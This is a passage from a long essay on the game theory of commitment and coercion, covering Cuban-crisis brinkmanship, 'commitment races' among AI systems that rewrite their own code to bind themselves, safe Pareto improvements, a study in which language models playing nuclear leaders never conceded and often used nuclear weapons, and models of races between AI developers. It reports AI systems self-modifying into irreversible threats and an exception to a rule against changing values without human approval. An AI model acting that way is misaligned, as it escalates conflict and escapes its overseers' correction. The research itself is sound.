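If a quarter of the risk remains after the opponent gives in, the threatener's best average payoff falls from about 12 to 6, and if half remains, no threat is worth making. A reputation for madness therefore helps only if the leader seems unpredictable while the opponent resists and reliable once it gives in. LeMay wanted to attack Cuba even after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw his missiles. If Khrushchev had thought Kennedy could not restrain such generals, he would have had little reason to retreat.

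After Khrushchev's second letter, some of Kennedy's advisers thought that hard-liners had forced Khrushchev to write it, or even that he was no longer in charge. Their mood hardened and they went on preparing an air strike, but Kennedy secretly offered the trade that the letter had asked for. Khrushchev's apparent loss of control may have helped him get better terms while bringing an attack on Cuba closer.

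### Nuclear threats in other crises

Comparisons across many crises have not clearly shown how much nuclear weapons help a government get its way. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, argues that they are poor tools for coercion, partly because they are of limited use for conquering territory. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), other studies have found no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on crisis outcomes.

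*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* suggests that these studies disagree because they combine different kinds of crisis. It describes four kinds, only one of which is brinkmanship. An average across all four could therefore be close to zero even if deliberately created risks decided some crises.

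## Racing to commit first, and proposed remedies

On the last weekend of the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev could each still back down. A side that commits irrevocably gives up that freedom and, as with Schelling's crossed letters, benefits only if the other side hears of the commitment in time. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. The AI researcher Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. Kokotajlo was mainly worried about future AI systems that could bind themselves by rewriting their own code, but much of the argument also applies to people and governments.

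### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. A bargainer who cares only about consequences yields to any commitment it has learned of, if yielding is better than breakdown.
2. Each side therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.
3. This pushes both sides to commit too early, before they know much about each other.
4. Commitments made in ignorance may clash.

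The first step depends on Kokotajlo's sense of caring only about consequences, in which a bargainer ignores how its situation came about. If B has bound itself to demand 80, A can take 20 or get nothing, so it takes 20 even if B made the commitment to exploit it. A would also exploit B this way if it could, which is why Kokotajlo calls such bargainers both bullies and cowards.

In the second step, "before" refers to what each side has learned, not to clock time. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, A gains nothing from committing a day earlier. But if B reads A's program on Monday, works out what A will commit to on Friday, and adapts to that commitment, A has in effect moved first.

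For the third step, Kokotajlo compares the race to the centipede game, in which two players would both gain by waiting but each does better by stopping just before the other. Suppose the surplus is worth 100 now and grows by 10 for every month the two sides spend studying their situation, for up to a year. They take turns, month by month, deciding whether to commit. Whoever commits takes 80% of the surplus at that point, and if neither commits, they split the final 220 evenly.

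The side that decides in month 11 gets 168 by committing and 110 by waiting, so it commits and leaves the other with 42. The other side foresees this and commits in month 10 to get 160. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the first side to decide commits immediately. It gets 80 and the other gets 20, although each could have had 110.

Kokotajlo illustrates the fourth step with two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One considers any demand above the Nash bargaining solution unfair, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Years later they meet and discover the difference, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

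The two standards agree in a simple division of 100 units. But suppose A has no use for more than 60. The Nash solution is still 50–50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 37.5 and B 62.5, because each then has 62.5% of its maximum. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai–Smorodinsky, their claims add up to 112.5. Both sides think they are asking only for their fair share, and each is bound to punish the other.

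### Would capable bargainers avoid the race?

Concern for reputation can make a bargainer refuse a demand that it would accept if it never had to bargain again. Suppose an opponent demands 80 of a surplus of 100. Giving in gains A 20 now, but leads each of its next three opponents to demand 80 instead of splitting evenly. A would lose 30 in each of those bargains, or 90 in total, so it should refuse. If the present surplus were 100 times larger than the later ones, giving in would gain A 2,000, and A should give in despite the damage to its reputation.

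Kokotajlo accepts that in everyday life, reputation usually matters more than the immediate gain. But he suggests that AI systems might face much larger stakes, be harder to retaliate against, or not expect to meet others who know how they behaved. He gives no evidence that these conditions are likely, and says he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

A bargainer can also refuse to reward commitments made to exploit it. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, discusses a popular version called the "Fair Policy". A bargainer using this policy makes a fair demand and rejects unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. If A thinks 50 is fair and B demands 60, A accepts slightly less than 50/60 of the time. B then averages slightly less than 50 and would have done better by demanding 50.

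| B's demand | A accepts slightly less often than | A's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 21 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 |

This policy also makes disagreements about fairness less dangerous. In the example with two standards, A would accept B's demand for 62.5 almost 80% of the time instead of going to war.

DiGiovanni objects that the policy solves the problem only if nearly everyone follows it, or if opponents choose their demands in response to it. An opponent may have committed without looking at A's policy, for the same reason that A committed without looking at the opponent's. Suppose B gets an average of 49 when it demands 80 from A, because A sometimes refuses. That is 1 less than B would get from a fair demand of 50, but B would get 30 more by demanding 80 from an opponent who always gives in. B therefore does better by demanding 80 if it thinks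 more than about 3% of opponents always give in.

If A always refused, B would have to think that more than 62.5% of opponents give in. Always refusing deters more opponents, but A gets nothing from the rest, instead of about 12 on average.

Another objection is that any AI system capable enough to be dangerous would foresee the trap. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may affect a system before it becomes that capable. DiGiovanni adds that a gamble can be worth taking even if both sides would regret losing it, so intelligence alone doesn't rule out conflict.

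Some theorists hope to avoid hasty commitments by designing "updateless" agents, which follow the plan that would have seemed best before they learned anything about their situation. Such an agent can keep thinking and still act as if it had committed wisely at the start. But DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents would both disregard what they learned about each other's demands, which puts them back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. He still thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds many of the arguments for confidence weak.

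*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that bargainers have no real need to hurry, because each has to settle its commitment only before it examines the other side's. It can therefore put off looking until it has thought the matter through. The author withdrew much of this within days, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that the solution works at 75%, citing the risk that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough for the other side's threats to work.

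Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". Suppose A plans to refuse all threats except those from opponents who committed themselves without knowing about this exception. A yields to such an opponent and gets 20 instead of nothing. The exception can't encourage anyone to make such a commitment, because it doesn't apply to those who know about it. A therefore has every reason to include it, and opponents who commit blindly then do well. The author still thought a milder response to small clashes might prevent disaster.

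### Delays and conditional commitments

The Boomerang protocol would give bargainers time to discover that their commitments clash before they are bound by them. All parties would register their commitments in a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each was registered. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, during which each party would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the party that registered later could make its decision depend on the other's.

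Suppose A registers a demand for 80 at noon, and B registers the same demand one second later without seeing A's. During the delay they discover the clash. B decides to withdraw if A's demand stands, A keeps its demand, and they settle on 80–20. The decisions have to be sealed. Otherwise, A could end the delay early by announcing that it would never withdraw. For the same reason, anyone who learns a decision too soon can cancel the commitment.

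The protocol avoids breakdown in this example, but a one-second lead is worth 60 units to A. B may still keep its demand, hoping that A will lose its nerve or wanting to build a reputation for ruthlessness. A more basic problem is that the protocol must forbid immediate commitments, so a party that can make one elsewhere has little reason to join.

A conditional commitment depends on what the other side does or commits to. It works well in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the earlier example where commitments held half the time, each side expected 37.5 if both attempted to commit and 50 if neither did. If the two sides act through programs that can read each other's code, both could use a program that stays flexible when the other program is identical and otherwise attempts to commit. Each side then gets 50, and a side that switched to a more aggressive program would get only 37.5.

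This works because both sides prefer the same alternative to conflict. In a dispute over who gets 60 and who gets 40, each side would write a program that favoured itself. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. By the time either system can check what the other has done, the demands already clash.

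To avoid a clash, each system could instead demand 60 unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But if A's fallback is to take whatever is left, B can exploit this by demanding 90, leaving A with 10. A may foresee this and keep its demand unconditional, and if B does the same, their demands will clash.

### Limiting the damage from a clash

Bargainers who can't prevent every clash may still be able to make small ones less destructive. In the 2025 post's example, both sides commit to 51% of a pie before seeing the other's demand. Each side destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point more for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, because each is then 4 points short and so destroys 2 points of the other's remaining 49.

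The extra punishment is meant to deter large demands. Without it, a side that demanded 70 against the other's 51 could still keep 49, so it would lose nothing by trying. Under the full rule, it ends up with 28 and the other side gets 9.

When the demands are equal, this rule destroys three times the amount by which they exceed the pie:

| Each side's demand | Excess over 100 | What each side gets |
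|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | 47 |
| 55 | 10 | 35 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 66 | 32 | 2 |

The rule therefore protects bargainers who nearly agree about what is fair, but not two sides that both demand two thirds.

DiGiovanni also examines an alternative by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which each side first offers what it considers fair. Each side then makes a series of offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until the two series meet. In the earlier example, A thinks 50–50 is fair and B thinks 37.5–62.5 is. If each new offer lowers the share of the side making it by 5 and the other side's by 1, they meet at about 34 for A and 47 for B. They lose about 19 of the 100 units to the disagreement instead of all 100. Neither side gains by insisting on its own standard, since A would have got 37.5 under B's standard and B would have got 50 under A's.

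A side may still refuse a procedure that makes conflict milder. DiGiovanni imagines an AI system that expects its opponent to back down for fear of a terrible conflict. If both sides agree to the procedure, the opponent has less to fear and may demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure, which is harder than proving what it is demanding now.

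### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain or fight so that none of them does worse, whatever strategies they started with. A historical example is single combat between two champions in place of a battle between their armies. The two sides only need to agree on a less destructive way to settle the dispute if bargaining fails, not on who should win or what division is fair.

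The idea grew out of work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a version in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name "surrogate goals" in 2017. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published the first formal model in 2022. In this model, people have delegates bargain for them and can change the delegates' instructions beforehand. A change is safe if, under mild assumptions, it leaves everyone at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the delegates would have bargained.

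A surrogate goal gives an opponent something harmless to threaten. Suppose B threatens to destroy something worth 100 to A, B would lose 10 by doing so, and A's delegate gives in 80% of the time. On average, A loses 20 from threats that B carries out. A could make its delegate care just as much about a worthless statue, which B would lose only 9 by destroying. B would rather threaten the statue, since the delegate gives in equally often and B loses less when it refuses. A still makes the same concessions but loses nothing of value when the delegate refuses.

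CLR's April 2026 agenda also describes agreements about what to do after bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share of those values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will each try to take over without using the device.

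The benefit of an agreement not to use the device depends on how often bargaining fails. Suppose a clash leaves both sides with nothing if the device is used, and with 30 each on average if it isn't. When both sides try to commit to the whole surplus and each attempt holds half the time, a quarter of cases end in a clash. The agreement then raises each side's expected payoff from 37.5 to 45, without either side lowering its demand.

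This result assumes that the milder fallback doesn't change what the sides demand. In the earlier example, neither side could commit to more than 70. If commitments are 80% reliable and A attempts one, B stays flexible to protect the 30 it would lose in a clash. But if B would get 30 even after a clash, it loses nothing by attempting to commit too.

| What each side gets after a clash | Who attempts to commit | Chance of a clash | A's average | B's average |
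|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A only | 0% | 66 | 34 |
| 30 | Both | 64% | 37 | 37 |

The fallback reduces the loss from each clash but makes clashes so much more common that the two sides together lose about a quarter of the surplus. So A would refuse the agreement unless B could show that its demands would not change.

DiGiovanni sets out two versions of this condition. The first requires a side to demand the same amount whether or not its opponent joins the agreement. The second, stricter version requires a side to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its opponent would not join. Suppose a side asks everyone for 60 but would have asked for only 50 if there had been no prospect of an agreement. It meets the first version but not the second. It is unclear whether the second version is necessary.

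The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to use, which is another bargaining problem. DiGiovanni reports that in 2024 he and several colleagues found conditions under which each side would want to join the same agreement, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. But their proof assumes that the sides commit independently, can verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect opponents who stay out to bargain harder against those who join. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) shows that finding out whether a safe improvement exists can be done efficiently in some cases but is computationally hard in others.

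CLR expects advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but worries that early systems or their developers will accidentally rule these out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI system to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution that could also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when no human could be reached. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for such cases and considers the added risk minimal, but the agenda doesn't test that judgment. He also reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements.

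### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the 21 games had an explicit deadline.

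In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected model was told.

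No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and only 18% of the time after actual use of nuclear weapons. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned lesser nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war twice.

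Deadlines made a large difference. Leaving aside games against itself, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four, but it won six of the eight with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. In two of its losses to GPT-5.2, Claude predicted a milder action from GPT-5.2 shortly before it escalated. Payne warns that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

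These results don't fit the first step of Kokotajlo's argument well, because the models seldom yielded to threats. But the experiment didn't test that step directly, since the models could not bind themselves, so their threats were never true commitments. They behaved more like two bargainers who had both already decided not to concede. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side generally regarded the other's threats as credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh.

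Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The instructions may also have contributed, since one leader's profile described him as unpredictable and some scenarios included a statement that the attacker might not get another opportunity. The experiment had no human players in the same roles, so it can't show how much of the stubbornness came from the models rather than the game.

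In an earlier study, from 2025, Payne and a colleague analysed almost 32,000 decisions by language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile surroundings, where doing so badly hurt their results. GPT-5.2's restraint in the crises without deadlines resembles that cooperation, but its behaviour under a deadline suggests that a model's record in one setting is a poor guide to whether it will back down in another.

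## Which game AI developers are playing

The language models in Payne's simulated crises seldom yielded, whatever the consequences. The companies that build such models are themselves competing to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. A developer that visibly refuses to slow down can win a concession only if its rival would rather fall behind than race. The rival's preference depends on how dangerous the technology is, how much more dangerous a race makes it, and how bad it would be to lose.

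### Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt

People who favour racing often treat the contest as a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the earlier game in which both sides tried to commit though both would have preferred that neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view and rejects it. If the view is right, an agreement to slow down needs enforcement, because each side would break it if it could. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that such an agreement would be very unstable, since a side that fell months behind might never catch up.

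The contest could instead be a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In this game, each side wants to cooperate if the other will, and not otherwise. Mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both sides prefer cooperation.

A simple model from August 2026 shows how the risk of disaster decides between the two games. Two developers each choose to build or to pause. Winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and a disaster is worth *D* to both, where *D* is negative. If neither builds, both get 0. If anyone builds, disaster follows with probability *p*. If both build, they are equally likely to win. A developer's average payoff is then:

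- (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* if it builds alone;
- −(1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* if it pauses while the other builds;
- *pD* if both build, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out.

Against a rival that builds, building is always better, since the disaster risk is the same either way and the developer might win. Against a rival that pauses, building is better only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *p*|*D*|, which means:

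*p* < *W*/(*W* + |*D*|)

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below this threshold and a Stag Hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. But if a company's head values winning as much as he fears disaster, perhaps because he expects AI to cure ageing in his lifetime, the threshold is 50%.

Above the threshold, an agreement is possible but may still be fragile. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer should pause only if it thinks its rival's chance of pausing exceeds (1 − *p*)/(9*p*).

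| Chance of disaster | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|
| 11% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Just above the threshold, each side gains so little from a mutual pause that a small doubt about the other is enough to restart the race.

### When racing adds to the danger

The August model gives the same chance of disaster whether one developer builds or two. A race probably makes disaster more likely, because each side has less time for precautions. The following calculation extends the model, using figures chosen only for illustration. The chance of disaster is *p*₁ if one developer builds and *p*₂ if both do, with *W* = 1 and *D* = −9.

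| A developer's payoff | *p*₁ = 5%, *p*₂ = 10% | *p*₁ = 5%, *p*₂ = 30% | *p*₁ = 20%, *p*₂ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| It pauses while the rival builds | −1.4 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2.25 |
| **Game** | **Prisoner's Dilemma** | **Chicken** | **Stag Hunt** |

With risks of 5% and 30%, the payoffs have the same order as in the earlier game of Chicken. A developer that faces a committed builder loses 1.4 by pausing and 2.7 by building, so it pauses. In general, yielding is better when the extra danger from a race outweighs what the rival's success would cost:

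(*p*₂ − *p*₁)|*D*| > (1 − *p*₁)*W*

If a lone builder has a 5% chance of causing disaster, the rival will yield only if the chance in a race is above about 16%.

A visible refusal to slow down therefore works only in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival builds regardless of what anyone announces. In the Stag Hunt, the refusal backfires because a rival that might have paused now builds too, and the refuser gets −2.25 instead of 0. Even in Chicken, the refuser gains 0.5 but the rival loses 1.4, leaving them 0.9 worse off together than if both had paused. By contrast, Schelling's house buyer took his gain from the seller without destroying any of the surplus.

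If one developer visibly pauses in the Stag Hunt, its rival pauses too, so the two sides need only assurance. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rival builds alone. A developer could instead promise to pause only if its rival does. In Chicken, keeping that promise means racing against a rival that builds, which leaves the developer 1.3 worse off than yielding, so the threat to race is not credible without a commitment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat is credible, but each side would gain 0.5 by secretly breaking the agreement.

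No agreement is necessary if the two risks are 20% and 40%, because a developer then does better by pausing whether or not its rival pauses.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. We can't tell from such figures which game they are playing, even if we know how they weigh disaster against winning. We would need separate estimates of the risk from a single careful developer and the risk from several hurried ones.

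### How bad it is to lose

In the August model, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses when the rival has paused. It does affect whether a rival will yield. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good in the Chicken example, a developer that pauses while its rival builds gets −5.2, while one that joins the race gets −4.1. Neither will yield, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

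*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme version of this, a "suicide region" in which competition drives firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a net loss. In the model, whoever comes second has no chance of controlling the technology and faces certain doom, so even a slim chance of control is worth taking. If losing the race is as bad as disaster, a developer whose rival is committed to building should race, however great the danger. But if the risk from a lone builder is above the threshold, each developer would still rather pause as long as the other did. The argument therefore gives no reason to start a race, though it explains why one is hard to leave.

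*Against racing to AGI* argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates of racing suppose, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point is correct in a Stag Hunt, where a developer builds AGI mainly because it fears that its rival will. In Chicken, a rival convinced that it faced a committed racer would back down.

The speed at which AI developers build doesn't show which game they are playing. They would build at full speed in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in a Stag Hunt without trust, and in a game of Chicken where each expected the other to yield. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward racing. She compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The haste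 of the other cities is no reason to want the biggest horse. This matters because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless, and both arguments work only if the incentives favour speed.

### How much safety to give up

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this choice. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the teams don't mind who wins, and 1 if they think another team's success is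 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By giving up a little safety, a team raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*, and each win it takes from another team is worth *se*. But it also makes its own victories more dangerous, and with *n* similar teams it wins one time in *n*. The two effects balance when:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

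If this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. When the teams know one another's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. Disaster then follows 70% of the time. With an enmity of 0.5, the same leader can raise its safety level to 0.6.

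The next table applies their formulas with *μ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If *μ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

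Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. This result depends on each team choosing its precautions once, without being able to respond to another team's restraint. Teams also can't drop out, so the model can't show whether firmness would make a rival yield.

### More firms and commitments to go slowly

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

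In the model, a firm also expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, it expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm suffers from a disaster whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Similarly, in the Stag Hunt above, building alone has an average payoff of −1, yet a developer builds if it is sure its rival will.

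Extra resources always bring AGI closer. They also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can take more precautions, but more dangerous if it is above. A general limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms.

Bueno de Mesquita finds that if one firm credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. This is the reverse of Chicken, where holding back encourages the other side to press on. By the same logic, a credible promise to race would presumably make rivals hurry. He adds that a company may support industry-wide rules for selfish reasons, because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

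The effect of adding competitors depends heavily on the model. In earlier work on a contest for a dangerous prize, Polborn (2025) found that extra players made everyone less reckless. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity in equilibrium, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. None of these models has been fitted to data from AI companies, so they are more useful for identifying what could happen than for estimating how large the effects are.

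### Who slows down first

A 2019 online discussion about AI races considered a case in which two developers have cut so many corners that one has a 99% chance of causing disaster if it finishes first, and the other a 98% chance. One participant thought that without coordination, both would keep cutting corners. Another replied that either could do better by publicly giving up, since the remaining developer would then have time to reduce its risk to about 1%.

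With the earlier payoffs, a developer that gives up gets 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−9), or about −1.1, while one that finishes first with a 99% chance of disaster gets −8.9. So it should yield, but it would much prefer the other side to yield and leave it with 0.9. The first participant accepted this and concluded that the game was now something like Chicken, in which each side would want to force the other to de-escalate first. This holds only if a developer can still slow down safely once its rival has yielded. If it had committed to racing at full speed, its rival would gain little by yielding.

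In a later proposal, the developer that is behind pauses first and proves to the leader that it has paused. The leader then pauses too, until the laggard resumes or more time would no longer make the technology safer. This can benefit a laggard that would have lost anyway, because the winner will be more careful.

Suppose the leader faces a 15% chance of disaster if it hurries and 10% if it takes its time. The payoffs for winning, losing and disaster are 1, −1 and −9 as before. If the laggard keeps racing, the risk is 15% whoever wins. If it pauses and the leader uses the extra time, the laggard's expected payoff is −1.8. The laggard does better by racing only if its chance of winning is above about 24%. If the leader's lead is safe, taking the extra time raises its expected payoff from −0.5 to 0. It does better by taking that time as long as the chance of being overtaken during the pause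 is below about 28%.

The laggard therefore has to think that it has little chance of catching up, that second place is worth little, and that the leader's victory would be better than disaster. A laggard that considers the leader evil may not believe that its victory would be better. The leader has to be able to check that the pause is real and to keep its lead if the laggard starts again. The proposal is easier to carry out when the gap is large, but a leader can widen the gap by racing harder, which adds to the danger the pause is meant to reduce. The proposal also leaves the leader with great power.

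### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm can pause in return for a rival's pause only if it can tell what the rival is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. The firms can race or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

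A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as it develops at top speed and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival does. If the chance of disaster per year is the same whenever technology is ahead of safety, two cutoffs separate three cases:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

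Suppose *α* is 100% a year, *β* is 80%, *g* is one half, and the firms discount future profits at 50% a year. The cutoffs are then 10% and 50% a year. At a risk of 20% a year, permanent pacing is worth 1/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5 times a firm's current annual profit, and permanent racing is worth 1/(0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2) = 2 times. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, as in a Stag Hunt. Below a risk of 10% a year, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so the game isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. The firms in the model count only their own profits, so the public might still want them to stop.

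A firm's internal models may be well ahead of those it has released. If its rival sees progress only after a delay, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before the rival responds. With the same figures, secret racing is worth 2.2 times current profit if the rival finds out after three months, and 2.8 times if it takes a year. Pacing is worth 2.5 times current profit, so it can last only if the delay is shorter than about eight months. With a longer delay, both firms would still prefer mutual pacing, but each would gain by cheating, which turns the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

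Information thus makes the race safer here but more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The firms here can respond to what they see, so openness makes cheating less profitable. The teams in the earlier model used information only to work out how much safety they could give up.

Openness has another drawback when firms doubt each other's good sense. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and all the danger comes from further development. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but would rather stop second. Each also fears that its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, much like an obstinate type in bargaining.

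In the main example, racing leads to disaster at a continuous rate of 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. The table shows the average payoff, as a multiple of current annual profit, for a firm that thinks there is only a 1 in 11 chance that its rival is rational. The first two columns of payoffs assume that a rational rival stops at once, and the last two assume that it stops only after learning that the firm has stopped.

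| Average time to notice a stop | Stop at once too | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.58 | 1.57 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

If news that a rival has stopped takes two years to arrive, two rational firms can just about rely on each other to stop together. If it takes one year, the delay is short enough that each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so both race until disaster. If it takes six months, stopping first is worth the risk because a rational rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm, even though a large one would help. With more trust, the firms could stop in all three cases.

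### Different beliefs and more than two developers

So far both developers have had the same estimate of the danger, but in practice developers disagree about it. Suppose A thinks a race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster and B thinks the chance is 30%, while both put the risk at 5% if only one of them builds. A sees a Prisoner's Dilemma and builds regardless of what B does. B sees Chicken and yields, because it knows A's view and so expects A to build. A's optimism has the same effect as a commitment, even though A hasn't bound itself to anything.

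A developer that wants its rival to yield therefore has a reason to seem unworried, whatever it believes. If both are sincerely optimistic and the true risk is 30%, both build, and each loses 2.7 on average. Better evidence would help, but its effect depends on what it shows. Proof that hurried races are dangerous could turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, which rewards stubbornness. Proof that even a single careful developer would probably fail could turn the game into a Stag Hunt, or make pausing the best choice whatever the rival does.

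A third developer makes a refusal to slow down less effective. In the Chicken example, B yields to A because pausing cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. If C builds anyway and the risk stays at 30%, B gets −3.4 by pausing and about −2.9 by racing with a one-in-three chance of winning, so it races. A's refusal works only if B and C each expect the other to pause.

Assurance is also harder to provide in a larger group. Suppose a developer should pause only if it is at least 44% sure that nobody else will build, as in the Stag Hunt with a constant 20% risk. If each rival will independently pause with probability 90%, five rivals will all pause 59% of the time, which is enough. Ten rivals will all pause only 35% of the time, so the developer should build even though each one is very likely to pause.

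## What AI developers and governments have pledged, refused and threatened

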